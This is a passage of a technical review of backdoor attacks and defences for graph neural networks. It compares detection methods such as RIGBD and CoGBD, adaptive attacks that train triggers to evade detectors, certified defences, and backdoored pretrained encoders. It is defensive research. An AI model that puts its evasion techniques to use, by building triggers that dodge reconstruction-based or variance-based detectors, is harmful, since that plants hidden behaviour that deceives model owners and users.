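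RIGBD looks for nodes whose predictions depend on a few edges. It trains a model on the poisoned graph, deletes random edges many times, and measures how much each node's prediction varies. Suppose a poisoned node has a 0.95 probability of belonging to the target class with its trigger attached and 0.05 without it. If RIGBD deletes the trigger's edge half the time, the variance is $0.25\times0.9^2$, or about 0.20. A clean node whose probability moves between 0.9 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.0025. RIGBD then estimates the target class from the high-variance nodes and trains the model to give those nodes a lower probability of belonging to it.

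*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) compared these methods with several others, including its own, CoGBD. In the tests, the owner has only the poisoned graph and no clean data. One of the four attacks, SPEAR, has no trigger nodes or edges and changes about 2% of a node's own features, with a minimum of five. The table gives the highest ASR across four datasets (Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv).

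| Defence | Where it acts | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge deletion | Training data | 22% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | Training data | 60% | 23% | 100% | 99% |
| ABL | Training | 51% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| RIGBD | Training | 10% | 13% | 12% | 100% |
| CoGBD | Training data and training | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 7% |
| GNNGuard | Message passing | 39% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
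| Randomised smoothing | Predictions | 53% | 51% | 97% | 97% |

RIGBD stopped all three subgraph attacks but not SPEAR, whose attack success rate ranged from 62% on Cora to nearly 100% on Flickr. Deleting edges doesn't remove SPEAR's trigger, so the prediction stays stable. Pan and Chen confirmed that predictions for nodes poisoned by SPEAR varied no more than those for clean nodes.

RIGBD also did worse in Liu and Li's tests, which averaged results over supervised, contrastive and prompt learning. Under RIGBD, UGBA's ASR was 21% on Cora and 42% on OGB-arxiv, and DPGBA's was 22% and 60%. In Pan and Chen's tests on a supervised GCN, neither attack's ASR exceeded 0.02% on OGB-arxiv. RIGBD's effectiveness may depend on how the victim trains the model, although the attack settings also differ between the two papers.

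### How well a node matches its neighbours

CoGBD is meant to detect both attached subgraphs and altered features. It is based on what Pan and Chen call feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$H(v)=\text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u:u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\}\big).$$

For example, a node with features (4, 3) might have neighbours with features (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 5). The neighbours' plain average is (3, 4), and the node's score is its cosine similarity to that average, $24/25=0.96$. The next two rows show the effect of attaching a trigger node.

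| | Neighbours' average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Dissimilar trigger node (−3, 4) | (1.5, 4) | 0.84 |
| Trigger node made similar (4, 3) | (3.25, 3.75) | 0.98 |

A dissimilar trigger lowers the score, but one that copies the host raises it above its original value. Such a copy would probably do little to change the prediction, so an attacker would have to find features that both raise the score and change the prediction.

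On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average score of 0.83 in the graphs with subgraph triggers and 0.81 in the one poisoned by SPEAR. The nodes involved in the attacks scored lower:

| | Poisoned nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | 0.09 | None |

UGBA's trigger nodes score close to normal, as its similarity penalty is designed to ensure. Its poisoned nodes score clearly lower, but Pan and Chen don't give the scores of those nodes before the attack, so part of the gap may come from which nodes UGBA selects. SPEAR's gap is also much smaller on Flickr, where poisoned nodes score 0.31 and clean nodes 0.32.

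Pan and Chen present a theorem that every effective backdoor lowers the average score of poisoned nodes. For subgraph triggers, however, the proof assumes this drop instead of deriving it. Their measurements support the claim for the attacks tested but can't establish it for all possible triggers.

#### From the score to a defence

CoGBD doesn't apply a threshold to this score directly. It trains a GNN on the poisoned graph to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and its neighbours' combined features $m_i$. With $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{m}_i$ the reconstructions, a node's error is

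$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat{m}_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat{m}_i\rVert^2.$$

The last term is large when a node doesn't fit its neighbourhood. Most nodes are clean, so the GNN mainly learns to reconstruct clean ones. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats flagged nodes without labels as trigger nodes and deletes their edges. It treats flagged nodes with labels as poisoned and trains the final classifier to be less confident in those labels, adjusting the effect by how suspicious each node looks. (The printed formula for suspicion has the wrong sign, so a larger error would make a node less suspicious.)

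All three terms contribute. On OGB-arxiv, removing the last term, which corresponds to homophily, raised the ASR from 3% to 54% for UGBA and from 0.1% to 79% for DPGBA. SPEAR's ASR stayed at zero, so the term was not necessary for stopping this feature attack.

The full method kept clean accuracy close to that of an undefended GCN. On graphs without poison, CoGBD lost at most 0.8 percentage points and gained 0.3 on OGB-arxiv, where Dai and colleagues' edge deletion lost 3.3 points.

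The method achieves this despite many false alarms. In the SPEAR test on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD flags 3% of the training graph, or about 4,060 nodes, but only 565 nodes are poisoned. Even if CoGBD finds all of them, about 3,500 of the nodes it flags are clean. Clean accuracy probably holds up because these nodes are a small share of the graph and the training penalty is mild.

CoGBD doesn't have to find every poisoned node either. When it flagged only 1% of nodes under UGBA, it found all the trigger nodes and none of the poisoned ones, but the ASR was still zero. Once the trigger nodes have lost their edges, the model can't associate them with the false labels.

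The results for the smaller datasets are harder to interpret. On Cora, 3% of the poisoned training graph is about 69 nodes, but the detection rates reported for UGBA correspond to 117 correctly flagged nodes. Pan and Chen must have flagged more than 3% of the nodes in that test, and the same problem occurs on Pubmed. They also tried many values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and two other settings without explaining how they chose among them. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the settings that give the lowest ASR.

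The claim that CoGBD is universal is based on tests against three subgraph attacks and one feature attack, all using false labels in node classification. The claim may not hold for clean-label attacks. If CoGBD flags a correctly labelled node, lowering the model's confidence in that label interferes with ordinary learning as well as the backdoor.

### Checking the finished model and its inputs

Neural Cleanse needs only the model and some clean inputs. It searches for a class that unusually small changes can move those inputs into. GTA defeats it by tailoring the trigger to each graph.

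Fine-pruning, another defence from research on images, runs clean inputs through the model, removes the units that stay mostly inactive, and fine-tunes what remains. It assumes that the backdoor uses units that clean inputs rarely activate. This is doubtful for a trigger such as UGBA's, whose nodes resemble real ones and pass through the same weights. The fine-tuning step may not help much either, since GFM-BA and TGPA kept most of their success after fine-tuning.

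Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly thinned copies of the input, needs no clean data and can protect a model after training. Pan and Chen deleted half of the edges, which lowered accuracy on the Cora graph poisoned by GTA from 83% to 76%. SPEAR's ASR stayed between 83% and 97% across the four datasets because its trigger doesn't depend on edges. Deleting features as well might work better, although ABARC, which also uses feature triggers, withstood a defence that did this.

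### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well in tests simply because the attacks were designed without it in mind. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and tries to evade it. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the attack's usual loss and $D$ is the defence's suspicion score, the attacker can train the trigger to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}+\beta D.$$

UGBA's similarity penalty helps it evade edge deletion, but evading one defence may not help against another. In Pan and Chen's tests, UGBA's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 93% under edge deletion but at most 23% under outlier detection. DPGBA, which makes its features resemble real ones, kept an ASR of at least 94% under outlier detection, but edge deletion reduced it to 0.2% on OGB-arxiv. An owner might use both defences, though an attacker could respond by combining the two attacks' penalties.

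*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* includes an adaptive attack on its detector. A generator adds edges one at a time and learns to prefer edges to which GNNExplainer assigns low importance. This lowered the detector's average F1 score to 0.72, from 0.79 for random triggers. But the generator's loss includes only the importance of the new edges, not the detector's seven metrics. For example, it doesn't directly target degree variance, which the owner computes without GNNExplainer's output. An attacker who optimised against all seven metrics would provide a stronger test.

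Pan and Chen report no such test for CoGBD. CoGBD found UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv despite their nearly normal homophily, so an attacker would need to do more than make trigger nodes similar to their hosts. An adaptive attacker would train a copy of the reconstruction model and penalise triggers with large reconstruction errors. This seems feasible because the attacker in their threat model can see the training graph. It is unclear how much ASR the attacker would have to give up.

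Other papers have tested RIGBD against more attacks. BA-Logic and CP-GBA, which attach trigger nodes, also kept a high ASR against it, so its weakness isn't limited to feature triggers. Liu and Li also tested CP-GBA against the defence they call outlier detection, and the attack's average ASR was at least 91% on every dataset.

### When the user never sees the training data

Most of these defences are of little use to someone who downloads a pretrained encoder. Explanation-based detection, RIGBD and CoGBD look for poison in the training data, but this user has only the finished encoder and some clean data for the new task. Applied to the clean data, these methods can't find the samples that the attacker used during pretraining. CP-GBA's tests don't show which defence would suit this user, because they put the poison in data that the victim trains on.

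The user can still examine the encoder, fine-tune it or check its inputs. In principle, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning could be used here, since they need only a model and clean inputs. But Neural Cleanse would need a classifier on top of the encoder, and the user would have to repeat the search for a trigger for each new task. If the attacker hasn't altered the encoder, as with GFM-BA and GCBA's natural backdoor, neither method has an altered part to remove.

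Input checks can be used whether or not someone has tampered with the encoder. A user could train CoGBD's reconstruction model on their own clean graph and look for large errors around newly attached nodes. This would be a new use of the method, and Pan and Chen's results don't show how well it would work. GFM-BA and CrossBA are both designed to keep trigger features close to the host's, so simple similarity checks may miss the triggers.

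Using a language model to produce node features may also make a graph neural network more robust. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, from March 2026, studies this for poisoning that changes the graph's structure without planting a trigger. Resistance to that kind of poisoning wouldn't imply resistance to backdoors, which give the model a consistent pattern to learn. Xue and colleagues' successful attack on GraphCLIP, which gets its node features from a language model, is more relevant here.

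## Guarantees against triggers and poisoned training data

Empirical defences stop particular attacks in tests, but a new attack may still get past them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. A backdoor requires changes to both the training data and the test input, and most certificates for GNNs cover only one of these. Some cover both, but the one in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2025) applies only to altered node features and to idealised GNNs with infinitely wide layers.

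A test-time guarantee means that no trigger up to a certain size can change a trained model's prediction for a given test graph, whether or not the model is backdoored. A training-time guarantee means that an attacker who changes no more than a certain number of training samples cannot alter the prediction for a given test graph, even if that graph contains a trigger.

Neither guarantees that the prediction is correct. Suppose the limit were high enough to cover the whole of Zhang and colleagues' attack. A test-time guarantee would give a triggered fake account the label it gets from the poisoned model without the trigger, which on Twitter was "genuine" for 28% of fake accounts. A training-time guarantee would give it the label that a clean model assigns to the triggered account, which was "genuine" for 24%. On COLLAB, the corresponding figures are 37% and 52%, so even a perfect training-time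 guarantee could leave half of the triggered graphs in the target class. (These figures come from ordinary classifiers. A certified one would have its own error rates.)

### Voting over random samples of a test graph

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against randomised subsampling, a form of randomised smoothing that comes with a test-time guarantee. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s=n(n-1)/2$ node pairs. The defence picks $z$ of them at random, deletes every edge outside this selection, recomputes the node degrees and classifies the resulting graph. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. By default, it keeps 10% of the pairs and takes 100 samples.

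A trigger that changes $R$ pairs has no effect on a sample that contains none of them. The probability of drawing such a sample is $\binom{s-R}{z}/\binom{s}{z}$. At worst, the attacker controls the label of every other sample. If the winning label has a share $p$ of the votes without the trigger, it therefore keeps at least $p-1+\binom{s-R}{z}/\binom{s}{z}$ with it. The label still has a majority if this is more than one half, which gives the condition

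$$\binom{s-R}{z}>(1.5-p)\binom{s}{z}.$$

The true share is unknown, so the defence uses its samples to calculate a lower bound, $p$, with 99.9% confidence. Overwriting the edges among $T$ nodes changes at most $R=T(T-1)/2$ node pairs. The certified trigger size is the largest $T$ that meets the condition.

For a graph with 20 nodes, $s=190$ and 10% of the pairs is $z=19$:

| Changed pairs $R$ | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
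|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples without a changed pair | 73% | 59% | 53% | 47% |

With $p=0.95$, this share has to exceed 55%, so the certificate covers up to five changed node pairs. That is enough for a trigger of three nodes, which has three pairs, but not for one of four nodes, which has six. Even with $p=1$, the share has to exceed 50%, and the certificate covers triggers of at most four nodes.

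The default settings can't reach $p=1$. If all 100 samples agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100}$, or 0.933, which certifies three nodes. A larger graph doesn't help, because a 10% sample misses $R$ given pairs with probability about $0.9^R$ at any graph size. Taking 1,000 samples would raise the limit to four nodes. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions hardly change with more than about ten samples, but if all ten agree, the lower bound is 0.501, which is too low to certify any nodes.

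Three nodes are 5% of an average Twitter graph, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that every certified size on Twitter was below 10% of the average graph. Their default trigger has 13 nodes. To certify 13 nodes in a 63-node graph, the defence could keep at most 13 of the 1,953 node pairs, even if all 100 samples agreed. Only about seven of the 13 would be edges, which would give a GNN very little graph structure to use.

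#### What subsampling did to the attack

Against triggers of 20% of the average graph size, subsampling lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Twitter by 39 percentage points, and clean accuracy fell by only 2 points. Against triggers of 30%, the ASR fell by less than 1 point. (Another table in the paper gives an ASR of 35% under the default settings, which would be a fall of 47 points from the 82% without a defence.)

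Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure against larger triggers to the small certified sizes. But the 20% trigger is also far above the certified size, so the certificate explains neither result. The number of trigger pairs left in each sample may matter more. A 10% sample keeps about 8 of the 78 pairs in the smaller trigger and 17 of the 171 in the larger one.

The model also has to train on thinned graphs. After poisoning, a model trained on full graphs had a clean accuracy of 43% and an attack success rate of 97%, compared with 69% and 35% for one trained on thinned graphs.

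This certificate covers only changes to edges among existing nodes. An attacker can get around it by attaching new nodes or by changing node features that do not depend on the edges.

### Dividing the test graph

In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the random samples with a fixed division of the graph. They work on federated graph learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their graphs. Their defence assigns each edge and each node's features to exactly one of several subgraphs, using a hash function that turns a node's number into a seemingly random but repeatable value. The model classifies every subgraph, and the final prediction is the majority vote.

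Each edge or node the attacker alters can change only one vote, so the prediction is safe as long as there are fewer alterations than half the winner's lead. This guarantee holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, and it covers altered features as well as edges. It does not cover attached nodes, because every subgraph keeps the full list of nodes and a new node would appear in all of them.

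Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model is guaranteed to classify correctly under attacks up to a stated size. Yang and colleagues report that certified accuracy against 20 altered nodes and edges was close to the accuracy without an attack in some cases and moderately lower in others. A limit of 20 alterations covers any trigger that overwrites five nodes and up to ten edges between them, but not every trigger that overwrites six nodes. Tolerating 20 alterations requires a lead of about 40 votes, and therefore at least 40 subgraphs.

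Zhang and colleagues' 13-node trigger could alter 78 edges and the features of 13 nodes. A guarantee covering all 91 alterations would require at least 182 subgraphs, and dividing an average Twitter graph among them would leave each with fewer than six edges. This limit is about the same as for subsampling, although the two methods use different mathematics.

Yang and colleagues also report that, in tests on six datasets, their defence never assigned a graph containing one of their own triggers to the target class. They call this "certified backdoor accuracy", but it is a test result. The theorem behind it is only that the target class wins if it gets the most votes, so a different trigger could still succeed.

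### One vote for each part of the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a training-time guarantee by splitting the training data instead of the test input. A hash function assigns each sample to one of $k$ parts. The owner trains a separate model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produce the same model, and the models vote on each test input. Each poisoned sample the attacker adds falls in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

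Suppose that 50 models classify an account, and 35 vote "fake" and 15 "genuine". At worst, each poisoned graph moves one vote to the other side and cuts the lead by two. After ten poisoned graphs, the vote is tied at 25 to 25. The tie rule picks the class with the lower number. Zhang and colleagues number fake accounts 0 and genuine ones 1, so the ensemble would still predict "fake", and the certificate covers ten poisoned graphs. If 35 models had voted "genuine", a tie would go against them, and the certificate would cover only nine. In general, with $n_a$ votes for the winning class $a$ and $n_b$ for a rival $b$, the limit is

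$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-\mathbb{I}(b<a)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the rival that gives the smallest limit counts. Altering a sample that is already in the dataset amounts to deleting one and adding another, so it can change two votes.

The certificate depends only on the number of poisoned samples, so it applies equally to fixed and generated triggers, to features of any kind, and to correct and incorrect labels. On image data, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test set against more than 500 inserted images for MNIST but only nine for CIFAR-10.

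This method suits datasets of separate graphs because each graph stays whole, no messages pass between graphs, and each part is a smaller but otherwise ordinary dataset. But the parts can become very small. A guarantee that covers the 49 poisoned graphs in the Twitter attack requires a lead of 98 votes, which takes at least 98 models, each trained on about ten graphs.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this limit applies to every defence. If a learner needs $n$ clean samples to make accurate predictions, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned samples proportional to $N/n$. The paper proves this in several special cases. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and improving it further depends on finding learners that need less data. The constant itself may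 still be improved. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the data into smaller pieces and combines copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets.

#### Dividing every training graph

PGNNCert, the method Li and colleagues propose, divides each training graph into 60 subgraphs. The first model trains on the first subgraph of every graph, the second model on the second, and so on, so changing one edge affects only one model's vote. The table gives certified accuracy on two sets of proteins. Bagging, the comparison method, trains each model on a random selection of whole graphs.

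| Changed training edges | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, PGNNCert | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, PGNNCert | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |

The comparison suits an attacker who changes one edge in each of many graphs. Bagging's guarantee limits the number of altered graphs, so a guarantee for five graphs holds however many edges the attacker changes in each. PGNNCert's guarantee limits the number of changed edges across the whole training set, and with 60 votes it tolerates at most 30. Zhang and colleagues' trigger changes about 38 node pairs in a typical Twitter graph, so a single poisoned graph would exceed that limit. A false label does even more damage because all 60 subgraphs inherit it, and PGNNCert's guarantee does not cover false labels.

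The design could cover both the poisoned training graphs and the trigger in the test graph, although Li and colleagues don't claim this. They divide the test graph in the same way, and each model receives only its own piece. A vote can change only if the attacker has altered that model's training pieces or its test piece, so changes to training and test graphs could count towards the same limit. With 60 unanimous votes, the limit of 30 changes would cover a four-node trigger, which changes up to six edges per graph, in one test graph and four correctly labelled training graphs.

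### A single network with few labels

In node classification, the owner has to divide the labels or edges of one network. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show how quickly dividing either one leaves too little data in each part. Cora-ML, a citation network, has 2,810 nodes and seven classes. If 40% of the nodes have training labels, splitting these labels into 281 parts leaves four per part, too few to cover every class. Splitting them into 80 parts already lowers the accuracy of a GCN from 79% to about 40%.

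Edges run out even sooner. Cora-ML has about 8,000, so with 50 parts each model gets 160 edges for 2,810 nodes, and most nodes have no neighbours at all. A GNN without edges classifies each node by its own features. An owner could train such a classifier directly, and no change to the edges would affect it. A certificate against altered edges is therefore useful only where its accuracy is above that of a features-only classifier:

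| Accuracy without an attack | Features only | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

On CiteSeer, the features-only classifier is both more accurate and immune to altered edges. Gosch and colleagues reran PGNNCert on node classification and found that its certified accuracy against altered edges was lower than the features-only classifier's accuracy on every dataset they tried.

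#### How ST-GPA fills the gaps

ST-GPA (Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation) adds artificial labels and edges to each part. To protect against false labels, it divides the labels among the parts but gives every model the whole graph. Within each part, it spreads the real labels along the edges to nearby nodes and keeps the 50 highest-scoring guesses per class as pseudo-labels. It then trains a GNN on these and adds that GNN's most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels before training the final model. With 80 parts, each part of Cora-ML starts with about ten real labels and gains 350 pseudo-labels in the first step.

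The guarantee still holds because each part produces its pseudo-labels without using labels from any other part. A false label may lead to many false pseudo-labels, but they stay within one part and affect only one vote.

To protect against altered edges, ST-GPA divides the edges into groups and trains a GNN on each group. For each group, it then links the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class and trains a second GNN on the denser graph.

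In tests with three types of GNN, ST-GPA brought accuracy without an attack back to about 80% when it protected labels, 76% when it protected edges and 67% when it protected both. Its certified accuracy is lower. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, it was 66.5% against false labels on 5% of the training nodes and 36.2% against 10%. LabelCert, an exact method that can handle only 20 to 40 labels, certified 68.7% and 32.6%. If the test stayed in that range, 5% is only one or two false labels. ST-GPA's figure for 5% also has a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so the two methods are hard to rank.

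ST-GPA can tolerate more poisoning on larger datasets. With 80 parts, it can tolerate at most 40 false labels, or 5% of the 843 training labels it used on Cora-ML. With 800 parts, it can tolerate at most 400 changed edges, also 5%. Protecting labels and edges together is much harder. The smaller datasets allow only about ten parts, and with so few, hardly any predictions are safe against even one poisoned label or edge.

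The results for edges need one more control, a version of ST-GPA with no real edges. With 800 parts, each model for Cora-ML gets about ten real edges, and nearly all the rest are synthetic, so this version could probably do almost as well and would be immune to changes in the real edges. Gosch and colleagues compare ST-GPA with a plain features-only classifier, not with this version.

The method also assumes homophily, meaning that edges mostly join nodes of the same class. On artificial networks, it began to help when 60% of edges did so and worked well when more than 70% did. The share is 81% in Cora, but it could be much lower in a network where fake accounts mostly befriend genuine users.

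ST-GPA does not cover most backdoors in node classification, because it assumes that the nodes and their features are clean. UGBA, for example, attaches new nodes, whose features every model would see. CBAG comes closest to the attack ST-GPA covers, because it changes only labels during training. To withstand CBAG's 27 false labels on Cora, ST-GPA would need a lead of 54 votes out of 80, such as 67 to 13. Even then, it would guarantee only the prediction that models trained on correct labels give the triggered node. That prediction could already be the target class, because CBAG's trigger consists of features typical of that class.

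### An attacker who controls pretraining

A training-time guarantee depends on keeping the voting models separate. If 50 models all start from the same downloaded encoder, a backdoor in it can change all 50 votes. Levine and Feizi's version for partly labelled data has a similar limit. Each model trains on all the unlabelled data and one part of the labels, so the certificate covers only false labels.

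An owner could instead pretrain a separate encoder on each part of the data. With 50 parts, that would take 50 pretraining runs, each on a fiftieth of the data. It would also help only against an attacker who supplies pretraining data, not one who supplies the encoder.

A test-time guarantee holds for any model, including one built on a malicious encoder, but in practice it offers little protection against the pretraining attacks described earlier. GTA changes node features, which subsampling does not cover, and GCBA, CrossBA and GFM-BA attach new nodes, which neither subsampling nor Yang and colleagues' division covers. Even when a trigger is small enough to certify, the guarantee preserves only the label that the encoder and classifier would have produced without the trigger, and whoever trained the encoder has influenced that label too.
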